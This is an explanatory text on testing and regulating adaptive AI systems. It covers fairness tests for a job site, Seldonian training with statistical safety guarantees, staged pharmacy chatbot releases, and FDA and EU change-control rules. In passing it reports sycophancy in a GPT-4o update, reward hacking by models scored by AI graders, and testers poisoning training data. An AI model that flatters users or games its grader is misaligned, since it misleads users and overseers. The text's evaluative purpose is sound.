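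Designers sometimes cap large weights to make the estimate steadier. A cap of 5 would raise the effective sample size to about 3,700, but the estimated invitation rate would fall to (300 + 400)/10,000, or 7%. The site would then wrongly conclude that the new policy was worse than the old one. Another approach, doubly robust estimation, predicts the results with a model and then uses the weights to correct the model's errors. It can work well if either the model or the recorded probabilities are accurate, but can fail if both are wrong.

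The formula would not help if the old software had always chosen the experienced applicant, because the site would have no records of newcomers. The site also has to log the probability of each choice at the time, because that probability is difficult to reconstruct later.

The method becomes less precise when a policy makes a series of linked decisions, because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, the weight for the whole series is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, so a few such records could determine the estimate. The old records also can't show how applicants and recruiters would adapt to the new policy, because they reflect behaviour under the old one. Designers need a simulation or a trial on real users to begin to explore that.

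### Testing by group and with hostile testers

When the software is ready, the site should compare its results for different groups of applicants. Assessors who do not know the software's ranking can rate a sample of applications, and the site can then check what share of the suitable people in each group the software ranked in the top 20. If the true shares are 20% in one group and 15% in another, the site needs about 900 suitable applicants from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If suitable women over 55 make up 3% of all applications, the site would have to sample about 30,000 applications at random to find 900 of these women, or search for them deliberately.

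The site can also submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a name or a date of birth. This test is sensitive to direct use of that information, but it can miss discrimination through related details, such as a career break. Comparing groups of real applications helps catch such discrimination.

*Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* (Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond) summarizes a workshop whose participants thought that experts could often spot harm to groups by inspecting the training data before development. They considered harm to individuals harder to foresee because it often comes from coding errors. They thought harm to society was probably the hardest to catch, since it can start small and become visible only at scale. These views are informed opinions rather than measured results. In an adaptive system, an early inspection can miss even harm to groups, because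 the data that cause it may not exist until after release. The job site should therefore repeat its group tests on each version in its 24-month simulation.

Hostile testers try to make the system fail. On the job site, they could hide keywords in white text, copy successful applications or pose as recruiters who invite only their friends. If the system is adaptive, they should also attack its training data and then wait for an update. Suppose the site gets outcomes for 50,000 applicants a month and the testers add 500 fake ones. The fake applicants make up about 1% of the total, but if they all claim to be forklift drivers and the site has 1,000 real ones, a third of its data on that job is false. After retraining, the testers should check whether honest forklift drivers have dropped in the ranking.

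Both kinds of test find only what someone thought to look for, which is partly why OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update. Testers from different backgrounds can think of more problems to check for, particularly if some have used such a site to find work.

### Whether assessments change products

The people who find a problem may not be able to get it fixed. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with machine-learning practitioners at six companies, four of which had formal ethics review teams or programmes. Practitioners described testing how systems performed for different groups of people and with adversarial inputs, before and after launch. But the people who identified social and ethical risks often worked outside the product team and had to persuade it to act. In some companies, teams could choose whether to have a review, so the projects that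 most needed one could go without it.

A large part of the problem was that companies rewarded product teams for launching features. An ethics analyst said that getting teams to address risks was hard because they "just want to launch the product". Another practitioner said that some recommendations could take months or years to carry out fully. Without clear guidelines on which fixes had to come first, product teams decided based on their own priorities and resources. Time pressure also affected the tests. One research manager described having a month to build a set of adversarial test cases, and the people choosing the cases had their own biases.

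The interviews show how a company can find a risk and leave it in place, but not how often this happens. Most participants worked for large multinational companies and lived in North America, and confidentiality limited what some could disclose. The interviews also do not compare similar products with and without an assessment, which would be the best way to learn whether assessments reduce harm.

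Outside pressure may make companies more likely to act on an assessment. Meta's settlement over housing advertisements, for example, came three years after Ali and colleagues published their tests. At the workshop that Einarsson and colleagues describe, participants proposed safety audits modelled on those of Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products. The organisation cannot ban a product, but manufacturers want its mark because it shows they have met a recognised standard.

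A company can strengthen its own assessments by deciding before testing which results will stop a launch. The job site could refuse to release any version that fails its 80% threshold for applicants over 55, and give the final decision to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch date. That person also needs access to the test data, because otherwise a product team that misses the threshold could change the definition of a suitable applicant until the software passes.

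## Training methods that enforce safety and fairness limits

A job site that releases only models that meet its fairness threshold must still decide how confident it needs to be in the test result, because a model can do well by luck in a test on a few hundred applicants. Some training methods make that decision explicit by returning a model only if a statistical test gives enough confidence that it stays within the user's limit. Otherwise, they return no model.

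### A limit on harm and a limit on error

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a general form for such methods. The user supplies a measure of unwanted behaviour, *g*, for which any value above zero is unacceptable. The user also picks δ, the largest tolerable chance that training returns an unacceptable model. If *D* is the training data and *a*(*D*) is the result of training on it, the algorithm must satisfy

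Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The researchers call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

The probability δ applies to training runs, not to people. If a firm could collect 100 separate data sets and train on each with δ = 5%, it should expect no more than about five unacceptable models. An acceptable model may still harm some users, since *g* is usually an average. The guarantee also counts a run that returns no model as a success. An algorithm that returned nothing in 95 runs and an unacceptable model in the other five would satisfy the guarantee, even though every model it returned was unacceptable. A developer therefore also needs to know how often the algorithm returns a model.

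### From data to a decision

Suppose a pharmacy wants to update its advice chatbot only if the new version gives harmful advice no more often than the old one. Reviewers score each test question 1 if only the new version's answer is harmful, −1 if only the old version's answer is, and 0 otherwise. The average score over all questions is *g*. A Seldonian algorithm would then work as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
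2. Use one part to choose a single candidate, the best-performing model that seems likely to pass the later test.
3. Use the other part to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's *g*.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "no solution found", in which case the pharmacy keeps the old version.

One way to compute the bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

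upper bound = measured average + *b* × √(ln(1/δ) / 2*m*).

Here *m* is the number of independent test cases and *b* is the width of the range of possible scores, which is 2 for scores from −1 to 1. Suppose the candidate's measured average is −0.03, which means it gave harmful advice 3 percentage points less often than the old version.

| Test cases | δ | Margin | Upper bound on *g* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
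| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.0245 | −0.0055 | Candidate returned |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0303 | +0.0003 | No solution found |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0774 | +0.0474 | No solution found |

The candidate is equally good in all three rows, but only the top row has enough evidence for the chosen δ. At δ = 0.05, the pharmacy would need about 6,660 test cases for this candidate to pass.

The split matters because an algorithm that tries many models on the same data may find some that look safe by luck. If 20 models are all unacceptable and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Testing a single candidate on data not used to choose it avoids this problem.

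Hoeffding's inequality works for any distribution of scores within the range, which makes it cautious. Student's t-test, a standard method based on how much the scores vary, usually gives a smaller margin. Suppose that in 5% of cases only the old version's answer is harmful, and in 2% only the new version's is. The t-test margin for 1,000 cases is then about 0.014, and the candidate passes. But the t-test is approximate, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on it quasi-Seldonian.

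### How accurate training can favour one group

Thomas and colleagues use an artificial hiring example to show why a limit may be necessary even with good data. Applicants' average aptitude is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. Each applicant's CV score equals their aptitude plus random noise, with equally large noise in both groups. The groups are the same size, the records are unbiased, and the model receives only the CV score.

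The most accurate prediction is two thirds of the CV score, because an extreme score is partly luck. This pulls every prediction towards the overall average of zero. The average person in group A has an aptitude of 1 and a prediction of 0.67, while the average person in group B has an aptitude of −1 and a prediction of −0.67. On average, the model underrates group A by 0.33 and overrates group B by 0.33, a gap of 0.67 that would remain with unlimited data.

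If the model multiplies the CV score by *k*, the gap is 2(1 − *k*) for *k* up to 1, and the average squared error is 3*k*² − 4*k* + 2.

| Multiplier, *k* | Gap between groups | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Reducing the gap to 0.1 raises the squared error by about 36%. Ordinary training minimizes that error, so it does not produce the fairer model.

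### Predicting students' grades

The researchers found a similar gap in data on 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. They used nine entrance-exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The constrained versions had to keep the gap between men's and women's average errors below 0.05, with δ = 5%.

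| Method | Gap, in grade points |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Regression with a small penalty (λ = 0.1) | 0.26 |
| Regression with a larger penalty (λ = 1) | 0.04 |
| Constrained regression | 0.03 |
| Constrained regression with λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Constrained regression with λ = 1 | 0.01 |

A gap of 0.28 could greatly affect admissions at a university that admits applicants above a predicted grade, because most students' grades cluster near the top of the scale. The constrained methods had slightly higher squared error than the standard ones, so they did not improve predictions for everyone.

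These results are weaker evidence about δ. The researchers predicted each student's grade after training on all the other students, so any two training sets were almost identical. The algorithm always returned a model, but that provides much less evidence than 43,303 independent successes would.

A second experiment used 250 training sets of each size to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, and tested five definitions of fairness. The constrained algorithms returned unfair models in fewer than 5% of runs for every definition and size. Standard methods usually returned unfair models, and two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often did so when they had little data. The constrained algorithms sometimes returned no model or a less accurate one when training sets were small, but with enough data they were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

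The limits in this second experiment were rather loose. The limit for equal selection rates allowed a gap of up to 15 percentage points, so the algorithm could return a model that predicted high grades for 60% of men and 45% of women. Thomas and colleagues chose these limits for illustration, and stricter ones would need more data.

### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

The penalty in the grade experiment is the simplest alternative to a constraint. Training minimizes

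squared error + λ × gap,

and the user has to guess a suitable λ, as with penalties for harmful exploration. In the grade data, λ = 0.1 made almost no difference. A limit of 0.05 grade points is easier to choose because a university can discuss what such a gap would mean for its applicants.

Even a well-chosen penalty is based on the gap in the training data, which may differ from the gap among future students. With λ = 1, the measured gap was 0.04, but the researchers concluded from the variation in their results that the gap would exceed 0.05 more than 5% of the time. The penalty method also returns a model even when it has very little data. Combining a penalty with the safety test works better because a poor choice of λ then leads to a less accurate model or no model, but rarely an unfair one.

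Providing the guarantee can require a lot of data. In the artificial hiring example, with a limit of 0.1, the version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a model more than half the time. The t-test version needed about 10,000 and still returned unfair models less than 5% of the time.

### Adjusting insulin doses

The same approach can limit changes to a policy. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and too much of it can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues simulated a calculator that recommends

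dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR,

where the best values of CF and CR differ from person to person. Take a blood sugar of 158, a target of 108 and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, the dose is 10 units. With CF = 10 and CR = 8.5, it is 12.1 units. For one simulated adult, the 10-unit settings were close to ideal, while the others frequently caused low blood sugar.

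A doctor set a range for each of the calculator's two settings, and each day the calculator used a new random pair from those ranges. The algorithm then used the records from those days to decide whether to switch to one of 27 narrower sets of ranges. It could switch only if it was confident that low blood sugar, weighted by severity, would not increase. Because there were so few options, it could test all 27 on the same records without splitting the data. It set δ for each comparison at 5%/28, which kept the total chance of error within 5%.

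A standard algorithm chose the option with the highest predicted reward. That reward penalized low blood sugar, but the algorithm often chose an option that made low blood sugar worse when it had little data. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 runs. It sometimes found a safe improvement after one month and always did with about 180 days of records. The standard algorithm became safe in at least 95% of runs after about 75 days, around when the constrained one began to recommend changes frequently, so the guarantee caused little delay.

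The constrained algorithm prevented only the harm that the user had defined. Under both algorithms, the simulated patient spent more time with high blood sugar. When the researchers instead prohibited any increase in high blood sugar, all 27 options either broke that limit or did worse on the main objective. In every run, the algorithm correctly returned no solution.

These patients were simulated, and the researchers warn against using the algorithm for treatment as it stands. The guarantee covers only the change of policy, so it does not protect the patient while the calculator tries random settings, some of which were dangerous in this experiment.

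### Bandits and language models

Metevier and colleagues (2019) extended the method to bandit algorithms in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*. "Offline" means the algorithm learns from logged decisions instead of experimenting on new people. On UMass Amherst's web page *AI Safety*, the Seldonian researchers report that they used real data to avoid unfair behaviour when predicting loan repayment and future crime, and when improving an online tutorial.

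Because the data come from an older policy, the safety test has to use off-policy evaluation, which can make it much less precise. In the job-site example, records of newcomers had a weight of 10. Weighting stretches the range of results from 0–1 to 0–10, so the Hoeffding margin is ten times as wide and the test needs 100 times as many records for the same precision. Other bounds need fewer records.

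*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models. People compare pairs of replies, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. One model learns to predict the helpfulness judgments and another the harmfulness judgments. Training maximizes predicted helpfulness under a deliberately strict limit on predicted harmfulness, and the trained language model then has to pass a t-test on separate prompts.

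Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods. A model counts as safe if its average predicted cost is below a threshold, so the guarantee depends on the cost model that makes the predictions. The cost model learns only from comparisons between replies, and adding 5 to every score would leave those comparisons unchanged. Zero therefore has no natural meaning as a limit, and a developer still has to find out which score corresponds to an acceptable level of harm.

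The t-test is also unreliable when harm is rare but severe. Suppose ordinary replies have a harm score of −0.02 and one reply in 1,000 has a score of 50. The true average is about 0.03, which is unacceptable. But a test on 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including no severe case, and the model would then pass. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality would reject this model because it accounts for the full range of possible scores, but it would also reject many good models.

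### Delayed effects and changed populations

A limit on immediate decisions can miss later harm, as in the earlier lending example, where equal approval rates lowered a poorer group's credit scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes ELF, an algorithm that applies the limit to later outcomes. The bank could define *g* as the average fall in borrowers' scores over the following year. A lending rule that lowered scores by an average of 0.35 points would have a *g* of 0.35 and should fail the test. The paper also proves that if a fair model exists, the chance that ELF returns one approaches 100% as the amount of data grows.

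ELF needs records of the long-term outcomes of earlier decisions. A bank that waits a year for each outcome can only test its new model on people who borrowed at least a year ago, and they may differ from current borrowers.

A change in who uses a system can break a limit even if the model and its users behave as before. Suppose *g* is −0.05 among people under 40 and +0.03 among older people. If 75% of users are under 40, the overall value is −0.03, which is acceptable. If the company expands to a new town and the share of users under 40 falls to 25%, the overall value rises to +0.01, which breaks the limit.

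Prinster and colleagues cite a 2022 extension that keeps its guarantee when the makeup of the population changes. According to UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, such methods can use data from one city to train a model that is fair in another with different demographics. In the example above, ignoring the margin for sampling error, the company could approve the model for any town where at least 37.5% of users are under 40. This works only if people within each age group behave the same way in both places. The toolkit's page also lists research on changing environments and on training data that an attacker has corrupted. The toolkit is free software, but it does not support some common models, such as random forests.

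Seldonian methods also offer limited help to an organisation that buys a finished model. Prinster and colleagues point out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own result but, unlike their method, cannot regulate a model that someone else has trained.

### Someone has to choose the measure

Thomas and colleagues wanted people without statistical training to be able to set limits, so their classification software lets users type them as formulas. For example, a university could require that the share of capable students the model wrongly rejects differ by at most 10 percentage points between men and women, or that neither share be more than 1.1 times the other. A model that wrongly rejects 2% of capable men and 8% of capable women meets the first requirement, because the gap is 6 points, but fails the second, because the women's rate is four times the men's. The software can enforce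 either formula, but the university has to decide which kind of inequality matters.

Some requirements are impossible to combine. In the artificial hiring example, the groups' true average aptitudes differ by 2, so

difference in average predictions = difference in average errors + 2.

If either the predictions or the errors are equal, the other must differ by 2. A user who demands a difference of less than 0.1 in both should therefore get no solution, however much data there is. This is an advantage over methods that accept conflicting goals and return a compromise. But a user who sees "no solution found" can't tell whether the goals conflict or there is too little data, and Thomas and colleagues leave explaining the result to future research.

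### Small groups and refusals

Small groups are the most likely to have too little data. To measure a gap, the Hoeffding version of the regression algorithm pairs each person in the smaller group with someone in the larger one, so the number of test cases equals the size of the smaller group. Suppose a lender tests yes-or-no decisions on 10,000 people, of whom 300 belong to a minority. With δ = 5%, split between gaps in either direction, the margin is about 16 percentage points. Even if the measured gap is zero, the lender cannot confirm that the true gap is below 5 points. To do so, it would need about 2,950 people from the minority, or nearly 100,000 people in total if it sampled at random.

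The t-test would need less data, and the lender could collect more on the minority. It could also combine several small groups, but then a model that harmed one of them might pass. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) acknowledges that when the data set, the allowed unfairness and δ are all very small, it may be impossible for any useful algorithm to provide the guarantee.

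The framework defines "no solution found" as a safe result because it assumes the organisation can keep its current policy. This is reasonable for a patient whose insulin doses already work fairly well. It is much less reasonable if the lender's current model discriminates against the minority, because the lack of data would then delay a fairer replacement. The lender should compare the new model with both the current one and the limit. If the algorithm repeatedly finds no solution, the lender should treat that as a reason to collect data or have people review decisions.

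### When the system changes what the test measured

The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. Records that depend on past selection can violate this assumption from the start. The 43,303 students had all reached university, because no one else had university grades to record. The gap measured among them may therefore differ from the gap among all applicants.

An adaptive system can also make the assumption false after release by changing how people behave. If the pharmacy's new chatbot seems more trustworthy, customers may start asking it about more serious symptoms. The candidate that passed with 10,000 cases had an upper bound of −0.0055, so the guarantee would no longer hold if the change in questions raised *g* by more than 0.0055.

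Repeated retraining adds to the risk even if people's behaviour stays the same. Thomas and colleagues note that after *k* runs, the chance that at least one has returned an unacceptable model can be as high as *k*δ. For monthly retraining with δ = 5%, the chance over a year is at most 60%, and can be as high as 46% if the runs are independent. The pharmacy could keep the yearly risk at 5% by dividing δ by 12, but it would then need about 83% more test cases each month for the same margin.

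The pharmacy could also leave room for changes in behaviour by requiring an upper bound of −0.02 instead of zero. The candidate with a measured average of −0.03 would then need about 60,000 test cases instead of 6,660. But the pharmacy would still be guessing that *g* will rise by no more than 0.02, and it can't check that guess until customers are using the new version.

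## Checking and limiting updates after release

The pharmacy can find out how customers react to a new chatbot only by releasing it, so it needs a way to limit any damage. How much control the pharmacy has depends on whether the chatbot stays fixed, changes on a schedule or learns continuously.

### Fixed, scheduled or continuous

| Choice | What happens after release | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Nothing changes until someone replaces the model | It goes out of date |
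| Scheduled updates | Staff retrain and test a new version, perhaps every three months | Known faults wait for the next update, which may add new ones |
| Continuous learning | Software updates the model automatically | A fault can reach users before anyone has looked at it |

A fixed model is the easiest to test, but it doesn't adapt when the world changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that shifts in patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions gradually make a fixed medical model less accurate. Suppose each year another 4% of the pharmacy's questions concern a medicine that came onto the market, left it or gained a new warning after training. After three years, the chatbot's knowledge is out of date for about 12% of questions, and it may answer them as confidently as the rest.

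Keeping a system fixed also means controlling everything around the model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a medical device built on generative AI can change through its prompts, its safety filters or how it looks up information. If the pharmacy rents its language model from another company, that company may also replace the model.

Continuous learning can correct errors soonest, but it leaves little time to check each update. At Cursor's fastest pace, a new version every five hours, a company would release more than 140 versions a month, too many for people to review individually. Skipping that review may be acceptable for a spam filter, whose users can quickly see and correct most mistakes. For medical advice, scheduled updates are a safer default because errors can be serious and hard for customers to recognize. Medical device makers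 generally go further and lock their models once regulators have authorized them, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing adaptive medical AI.

### Writing the update procedure first

The pharmacy should write its rules for updates before the first release, just as the job site should set its launch limits before testing. The rules might look like this.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What may change? | The chatbot's wording and follow-up questions, but not the maximum doses |
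| Which data may staff use? | Conversations that a pharmacist has checked, excluding all test questions |
| Which tests must the update pass? | Limits on harmful advice, overall and for each listed group of customers |
| Who approves it? | The chief pharmacist, in writing |
| How does the release widen? | To 1% of customers, then 5%, 20% and everyone, with at least two weeks at each stage |
| What brings back the old version? | A serious injury linked to the new advice, or a rate of harmful advice above the limit in any group |
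| What happens to stored memories? | Staff restore the copy from before the release and check later notes one by one |

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance on medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends comparing each update with both the original version and the previous one. Designers in any field can do the same. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot catches 90% of dangerous drug combinations, and an update passes if it is at most one percentage point worse than the previous version. Twelve updates could each lose one point and pass, together lowering the rate to 78%. If an update must also stay within two points of the original, the third one-point drop fails. The comparison with the previous version is still necessary, because a chatbot that had improved to 96% could fall back to 90% and pass if it were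 compared only with the original.

If staff test every update with the same questions, they gradually learn what passes, even if they never train the chatbot on those questions. The pharmacy can write new questions for each update and give them to all three versions, so that staff do not mistake a harder set of questions for a worse chatbot.

Using another language model to grade the answers is cheaper than paying pharmacists, but the updated model may then learn to get high scores without giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites measurements of reward hacking in models trained on medical scoring guides, and evidence that graders from different model families make some of the same errors. Much of this evidence comes from preprints. FDA's guidance sets no accuracy threshold for such graders, and the paper proposes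 that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected by an AI grader.

The grader may keep changing too. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops a theory for limiting how often a changing AI analyst wrongly approves an action, such as launching a feature. The analyst can approve the action, decline it or pass the case to a human expert. The pharmacy could likewise pass borderline updates to a human expert.

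If software releases updates automatically, nobody approves each version, so people have to approve limits on how it may change. The FDA suggests that manufacturers define these limits. It also asks whether every device will get the same update or each hospital will get its own version. Local versions may suit local patients better, but faults are harder to detect with fewer patients per version.

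### Why a small trial misses harm to a minority

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens access only if the results are acceptable. Staff should choose the first users at random, because volunteers may be more confident or forgiving than other users. Staff then compare the first users' results with those of users who still have the old version.

Suppose the old version harms 1% of customers and the new one harms 1.5%. The pharmacy wants an 80% chance of detecting this increase (the trial's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally safe. The number of people it needs in each arm is about

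7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two harm rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. The answer is about 7,700.

If the increase affects only one customer in twenty, such as people with kidney disease, each arm needs about 7,700 of those people, and therefore about 155,000 customers. A trial with 10,000 customers per arm would include 500 people with kidney disease in each, with about 5 cases of harm under the old version and 7 or 8 under the new one. It would have roughly a 10% chance of detecting the increase. Even if both arms had five cases, the result would be compatible with a harm rate that had more than doubled.

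Harm to a small group is much harder to detect from the average across all customers. If harm rises from 1% to 1.5% for a twentieth of customers and stays at 1% for everyone else, the overall rate rises only to 1.025%, and detecting that would take about 2.5 million customers per arm. The pharmacy therefore has to decide before the trial which groups to examine, and it has to know who belongs to them.

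The next table shows the lowest new harm rate that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting at each stage. The calculations are for a pharmacy with a million customers and an old harm rate of 1%, with equal-sized groups using the old and new versions.

| Customers with the new version | Detectable rate, all customers | Customers with kidney disease | Detectable rate, kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
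| 10,000 | 1.4% | 500 | 3.7% |
| 50,000 | 1.2% | 2,500 | 2.0% |
| 200,000 | 1.1% | 10,000 | 1.4% |

The early stages can protect people with kidney disease from a drastic fault, but not from a moderate one. The pharmacy could include more of them in the first stage, which would give an earlier answer but expose more of them to the risk. It could also measure an earlier and more common sign of trouble by having pharmacists review the conversations for missing warnings. To detect a rise in missing warnings from 10% to 15%, the trial would need only about 680 people with kidney disease in each arm. A missing warning is a proxy for injury, so staff would still have to track injuries.

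Checking more groups produces more false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a harmless update will set off one alarm on average. After an alarm, the pharmacy can pause the release while someone reads the conversations, and withdraw the update only if they confirm a problem or the harm is severe.

### Harms that need time or scale

Some harms appear after the trial has ended. Suppose bad advice takes 90 days on average to cause an injury, with the same chance each day. Only about 14% of the injuries will occur in the first two weeks. The pharmacy would then need about 54,000 people per arm, instead of 7,700, for a two-week trial to detect the same increase in eventual harm from 1% to 1.5%.

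The pharmacy can keep a small random group of users on an older version for several months and compare their health with everyone else's. If it updates the chatbot every month, though, this comparison can show that a series of updates did harm but not which update was responsible. The comparison group also misses any improvements, so staff should still give it urgent safety fixes.

Other harms appear only when most people have the new version. A navigation app can send 1% of drivers down a side street without trouble, but the street will jam if the app sends everyone there. A trial of a pricing algorithm in a few shops may end before rivals react. Staff should therefore keep monitoring after the last stage of a release, when no large group remains on the old version for comparison.

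### What to monitor besides average satisfaction

Satisfaction ratings can hide harm to a small group even when its members notice it. If ratings average 4.50 out of 5 and 5% of customers lower theirs by one point, the average falls only to 4.45. Customers may also give high ratings to advice that harms them, as in the GPT-4o update. The pharmacy could monitor several other signals.

| Signal | What it can reveal |
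|---|---|
| Harmful advice in a random sample of conversations, by group | Harm that customers did not notice or report |
| Customers who stop using the chatbot, by group | Dissatisfaction among people who leave no rating |
| How often pharmacists overrule the chatbot | Errors that customers cannot judge |
| How often the chatbot sends people to a doctor | A shift towards false reassurance or excessive caution |
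| Hospital visits among customers who agree to a follow-up | Delayed harm |
| The topics of new questions | Uses that the original tests did not cover |

Each record should include the chatbot version that gave the advice, so that staff can connect a problem to an update. The FDA asks device makers how they will track harmful events for each update and identify changes within groups of patients. It also asks how they will count wrong diagnoses that don't meet the official definition of an adverse event.

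According to *AEGIS*, FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, a gap it shares with the AI incident databases. The pharmacy should compare current results with a fixed baseline as well as with last month's results. If the rate of harmful advice starts at 1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a month, no single month's increase looks alarming, but the rate reaches 1.6% after a year.

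### Returning to the old version

Staff should practise rolling back to an earlier version before they need to, since even OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. The old version also has to work with current data and software, which may have changed since staff last used it.

Restoring the old model does not undo everything the new version did. Suppose the withdrawn chatbot wrongly noted that a customer can safely take a double dose of a painkiller. The old model would read that note and might repeat the advice. Deleting every recent note could be dangerous too, because one of them may record a new allergy. Each note should therefore be labeled with its date, its source and the model version that wrote it. Staff can then restore the earlier memory at once and add back the facts they have confirmed.

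Conversations with the faulty version also need a label, so that the next version is not trained to imitate the faulty advice. The pharmacy can use the same records to contact customers who received dangerous advice, since they may still be following it after the rollback.

### FDA's predetermined change control plans

Makers of AI-enabled medical devices in the United States can ask FDA to approve an update procedure together with the device. Congress wrote these predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022. A manufacturer with an authorized plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Under FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts:

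- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, how often it expects to make them and whether software will release them automatically.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. If an update fails its tests because of a fault that the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update.
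- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

FDA issued the current edition of its guidance in August 2025. A legal summary by Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describes an approach much like the one in the 2024 edition. The guidance is not binding, but an authorized plan has legal force, and FDA can seize a device or go to court if the manufacturer departs from it.

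The guidance includes a hypothetical monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained model also turns out to predict emergencies, the manufacturer needs a new application before it can advertise that ability. In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its plan. This also requires a new application, so a manufacturer can't change the test after finding it hard to complete.

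*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The update followed a plan that required the new version to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and results for subgroups could not be worse than the previous version's by more than a set margin.

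### How many devices have a plan, and how good the plans are

Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026). Of these, 43 (5.4%) had an authorized plan (Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026).

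Other counts of devices with predetermined change control plans differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them from 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. Poor records may partly explain the difference, since FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for 9 of the 34. In all the counts, most devices have no plan.

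Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public could learn about each plan. They found a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Of the plans with a notification method, 70% used changes to the label or instructions and only 33% used a message in the software, so a doctor who does not reread the instructions could easily miss an update.

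The radiology review scored public documentation from 0 to 8, and the average was 5. The summaries did not describe continuous monitoring or state how much performance must drift before the manufacturer retrains the algorithm. The full plans may contain this information, because manufacturers can withhold confidential details from the public. These studies measure how openly manufacturers describe their plans, and it is unclear whether devices with plans are safer.

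### European rules on systems that keep learning

In the United States, such rules come from agencies that each oversee one sector, whereas the European Union's AI Act covers many (*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, 2024). The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring software and many medical devices, but not the ranking of ordinary social media feeds.

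Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any of these feedback loops that remain. A lender could partly comply by collecting repayment data on some applicants its model would refuse. The article doesn't specify how much remaining bias is acceptable.

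Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles an FDA plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A provider that writes only "regular retraining to improve accuracy" can't be sure the exception applies.

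Providers must also declare the accuracy that users can expect. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that for a retrained system this figure should describe the training procedure, because the accuracy of one version does not describe the next. Suppose a hospital's software is 92% accurate today, but one in ten retrainings with the same procedure produces a version that is only 80% accurate. Declaring 92% would be true of today's version but would mislead the hospital about next year. Neither the Act nor FDA explicitly calls for an estimate of how often a procedure produces a version that fails.

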